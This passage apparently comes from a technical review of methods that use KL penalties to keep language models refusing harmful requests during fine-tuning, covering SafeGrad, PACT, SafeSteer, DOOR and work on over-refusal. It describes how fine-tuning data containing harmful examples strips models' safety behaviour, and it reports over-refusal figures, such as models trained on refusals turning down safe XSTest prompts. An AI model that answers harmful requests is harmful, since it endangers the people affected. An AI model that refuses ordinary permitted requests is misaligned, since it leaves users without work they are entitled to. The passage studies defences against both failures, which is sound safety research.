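Razin and colleagues did not include an explicit KL penalty on sampled text among these remedies. Such a penalty would at least apply to the harmful answers, but it might be too weak to prevent them. A drop in refusals from 74.4% to 33.4% can produce a reverse KL of as little as 0.37 nats, if the policy keeps the reference model's wording within each type of response. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.04 points of reward. Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, which would have easily allowed such a drop.

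DPO's effect on safety varies between models. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used DPO on an equal mix of safety and helpfulness preferences as a baseline. The average share of harmful requests answered unsafely rose from 3.8% to 15.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 4.6% to 8.9% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It fell from 5.3% to 4.4% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 2.9% to 1.7% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Displacement or the helpfulness data could explain the increases.

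### KL on alignment prompts

In supervised fine-tuning, the threat to refusals comes from new training data. In a typical case, a company lets customers fine-tune its aligned model, and one customer's dataset contains some harmful examples. The KL regulariser then uses the aligned model as its reference.

One option is to apply the KL term to a small, trusted set of harmful prompts. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use about 100 such prompts and minimise the forward KL from the aligned model to the model in training. They combine this with gradient surgery, which removes the part of the customer's update that works against the safety objective. If g_user is the gradient from the customer's data and g_align the gradient from the KL term, and their product g_user · g_align is negative, training replaces g_user with

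g_user − ( g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖² ) · g_align.

For example, if g_user is (3, −1) and g_align is (0, 1), the customer's gradient becomes (3, 0). This removes the harmful component and leaves the one unrelated to safety unchanged.

The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B after fine-tuning on a sentiment task in which 20% of the examples were harmful. SafeInstr is an earlier method that mixes safe responses to harmful prompts into the customer's data.

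| Method | Safety objective | Gradient surgery | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | No | 54.1 |
| SafeInstr | Supervised | No | 32.7 |
| SafeGrad | Supervised | Yes | 11.7 |
| SafeGrad | Forward KL | Yes | 4.4 |

Gradient surgery seems to account for more of the improvement than KL does, although separating their effects properly would require a run with KL and no surgery. KL matters more when safety data are scarce. With only 10 alignment prompts and 10% harmful data, the KL version gave unsafe answers 4.6% of the time and the supervised version 31.5%. Each prompt carries more information with KL because it preserves the aligned model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas supervised training teaches particular refusals. KL uses nearly twice the memory-time, mostly because training also has to run the reference model.

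### KL on safety tokens

If refusals depend on a small set of words, a constraint might need to cover only those words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose such a constraint, PACT, in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They select the 50 tokens whose next-token probability rises most, on average, from the base model to the aligned model along safe responses to harmful questions. These include "I", "cannot" and "Such". Adding a fixed bonus to these tokens' scores cut the base model's unsafe answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same bonus for random tokens had almost no effect.

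During fine-tuning, PACT applies a forward KL term to these 50 tokens at every position in the customer's training responses. When a training example is harmful, the reference model predicts the next token after a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. Even an aligned model may give refusal words a low probability in that context, so matching its predictions does little to preserve refusal. PACT therefore blends in a second set of reference predictions, made without the prompt, and gives them more weight when the harmful context appears to have weakened the model's refusal.

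Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a news-classification task with 10% harmful data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.6 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| No constraint | 83.7 | 52.0 | 95.0 |
| Qi and colleagues' constraint on initial tokens | 16.9 | 20.0 | 45.5 |
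| KL on all tokens | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| KL on safety tokens | 25.9 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Plus larger weights for more important tokens | 18.9 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| Plus reference predictions without the prompt | 6.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Plus less use of those predictions later in the response | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Restricting the KL term to safety tokens helped, but changing the reference model's input helped far more. The last step raised task accuracy by 0.4 points but made results slightly worse on two of the three tests.

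The constraint on initial tokens did well here but less well elsewhere. When the same Qwen model was fine-tuned with this constraint on GSM8K mathematics problems and 10% harmful data, it still gave unsafe answers to 80% of HarmBench requests, and its accuracy of 56.0% was no better than before fine-tuning. With PACT, accuracy was 80.9% and 29.5% of answers were unsafe. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news task with no harmful data barely affected safety, so a constraint had little loss of safety to prevent.

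### KL on benign prompts

Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. Training only on refusals raised the refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain dangerous-looking words, from 2% to 74%.

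Their remedy uses ordinary supervised training on refusals for harmful prompts. For benign prompts, it instead uses a forward KL term towards the original model, which is meant to preserve the model's willingness to answer them.

XSTest over-refusal was 15.2% when the benign responses came from another model and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written them itself and a filter had checked them, though unsafe answers increased modestly. The lower over-refusal fits the earlier chain rule, under which per-token KLs add up to the sequence-level forward KL only when the text comes from the reference model. The filter also changed, so López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim that the source alone explains the improvement.

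Benign prompts similar to the harmful ones were particularly useful for reducing over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on the same topic and added them to the KL data. On new prompts of this kind, over-refusal fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. These experiments show that the choice of benign data matters, but not that KL works better than supervised training on the same responses.

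### Forward or reverse KL for refusals?

Li and colleagues argue in *SafeSteer* that reverse KL suits refusals because it is mode-seeking, which drives the model towards a single, explicit way of refusing. They build a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the original model's internal activations, which makes it refuse almost everything, including 95–100% of harmless instructions. The original model, as the student, writes responses to 100 harmful prompts, and training reduces the reverse KL from the student to the teacher on 50 safety tokens.

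| Model | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) | Harmless requests refused before (%) | Harmless requests refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Safety improved clearly on the Qwen models and only slightly on Llama-3-8B. The student did not copy the teacher's extreme over-refusal, although ordinary instructions are an easier test of this than XSTest.

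Li and colleagues tested forward KL but reported results only for mathematics and coding, where the average score across the two was 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points lower than with reverse KL. These results support using reverse KL to preserve abilities other than refusal, but they do not show which direction produces better refusals.

Even the result on abilities may not be due to the direction itself, because a sum over only 50 tokens is not a true KL divergence. Suppose the teacher gives the safety tokens a total probability of 0.6. The reverse sum, Σ π_student · log(π_student/π_teacher), is lowest when the student gives each safety token 1/e of the teacher's probability, for a total of about 0.22. If the forward version uses the same kind of sum, Σ π_teacher · log(π_teacher/π_student), it is lowest when the student gives all its probability to the safety tokens. The forward version would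 then push the student's total far above the teacher's 0.6, which could by itself harm mathematics and coding.

On Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling the 50 probabilities so that they sum to 1 lowered the share of unsafe answers from 1.5% to 0.2% but also reduced the average capability score from 69.2 to 66.1.

López-Ávila and colleagues use forward KL, and their main experiments vary the benign data but not the direction. *SafeSteer* and *Safety for Whom?* do not contradict each other, because the first uses KL to pull a model towards a teacher on harmful prompts and the second uses it to keep a model near its starting point on benign ones. Reverse KL can also keep a model near its starting point. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) minimise it on benign prompts in *Every Sample Counts*.

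Reverse KL penalises responses that the reference rarely gives more heavily than forward KL does, so it is worth trying as a way to preserve refusals. If the reference complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts and fine-tuning raises that rate to 99%, the reverse KL is 9.1 nats and the forward KL is 4.6. The same argument applies to new refusals of benign requests. A direct test would compare the two penalties on the same prompts at equal task accuracy, and measure both unsafe answers and over-refusal.

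### When the reference does not refuse well

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's bad behaviour along with its good behaviour. Hounie and colleagues choose a reference that is helpful but unsafe, use KL only to preserve its helpfulness, and control refusals with separate constraints. The refusal probability must be above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each safe prompt. Constraining every prompt is stricter than constraining the average, since a model can reach an average refusal probability of 95% by always refusing 19 of 20 unsafe prompts and never refusing the other.

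If the starting model refuses poorly, it has to move away from its starting point to become safer. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The paper's own method, DOOR, combines supervised training on refusals with a loss that makes harmful responses less likely. Some of the supervised examples start with part of a harmful response, so that the model learns to stop and refuse. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing.

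The table shows how often the models continued unsafely when a response had already begun badly.

| Method | Llama-3-8B (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 6.0 |
| Supervised refusal training | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Zhao and colleagues also measured the KL between the trained and original models on responses to harmful prompts. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens. The supervised methods moved further from the original model and spread their changes more evenly across later positions, and W-DOOR moved furthest. DPO made safe tokens less likely after a harmful opening than under the original model. A strong KL penalty towards the original model would have opposed the changes that accompanied greater robustness.

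This is a correlation across a handful of methods, so it does not show that divergence makes a model safer. The methods also used different training data for what the model should do after a bad start. All of them helped much less with harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation, where W-DOOR lowered Llama's rate of unsafe answers only from 52.1% to 44.7%.

Moving far from the original model can also damage its general abilities. Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR barely changed Llama-3-8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. But when Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with W-DOOR as a baseline for *SafeSteer*, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 1.4% on GSM8K, a maths test, and from 61.0% to 30.5% on HumanEval, a coding test. Their setup differed, and strict answer formatting may account for part of the GSM8K result, but the drop in coding suggests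 real damage. A KL term on benign prompts could limit such damage while still letting training change the model's responses to harmful ones.

Training can also change a model most in the early part of its response without making it rely on a refusal phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and record a decision before it answers. The KL between the trained and untrained models is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. If a model like this is the reference, constraining only the first few tokens would miss much of the behaviour that keeps it safe.
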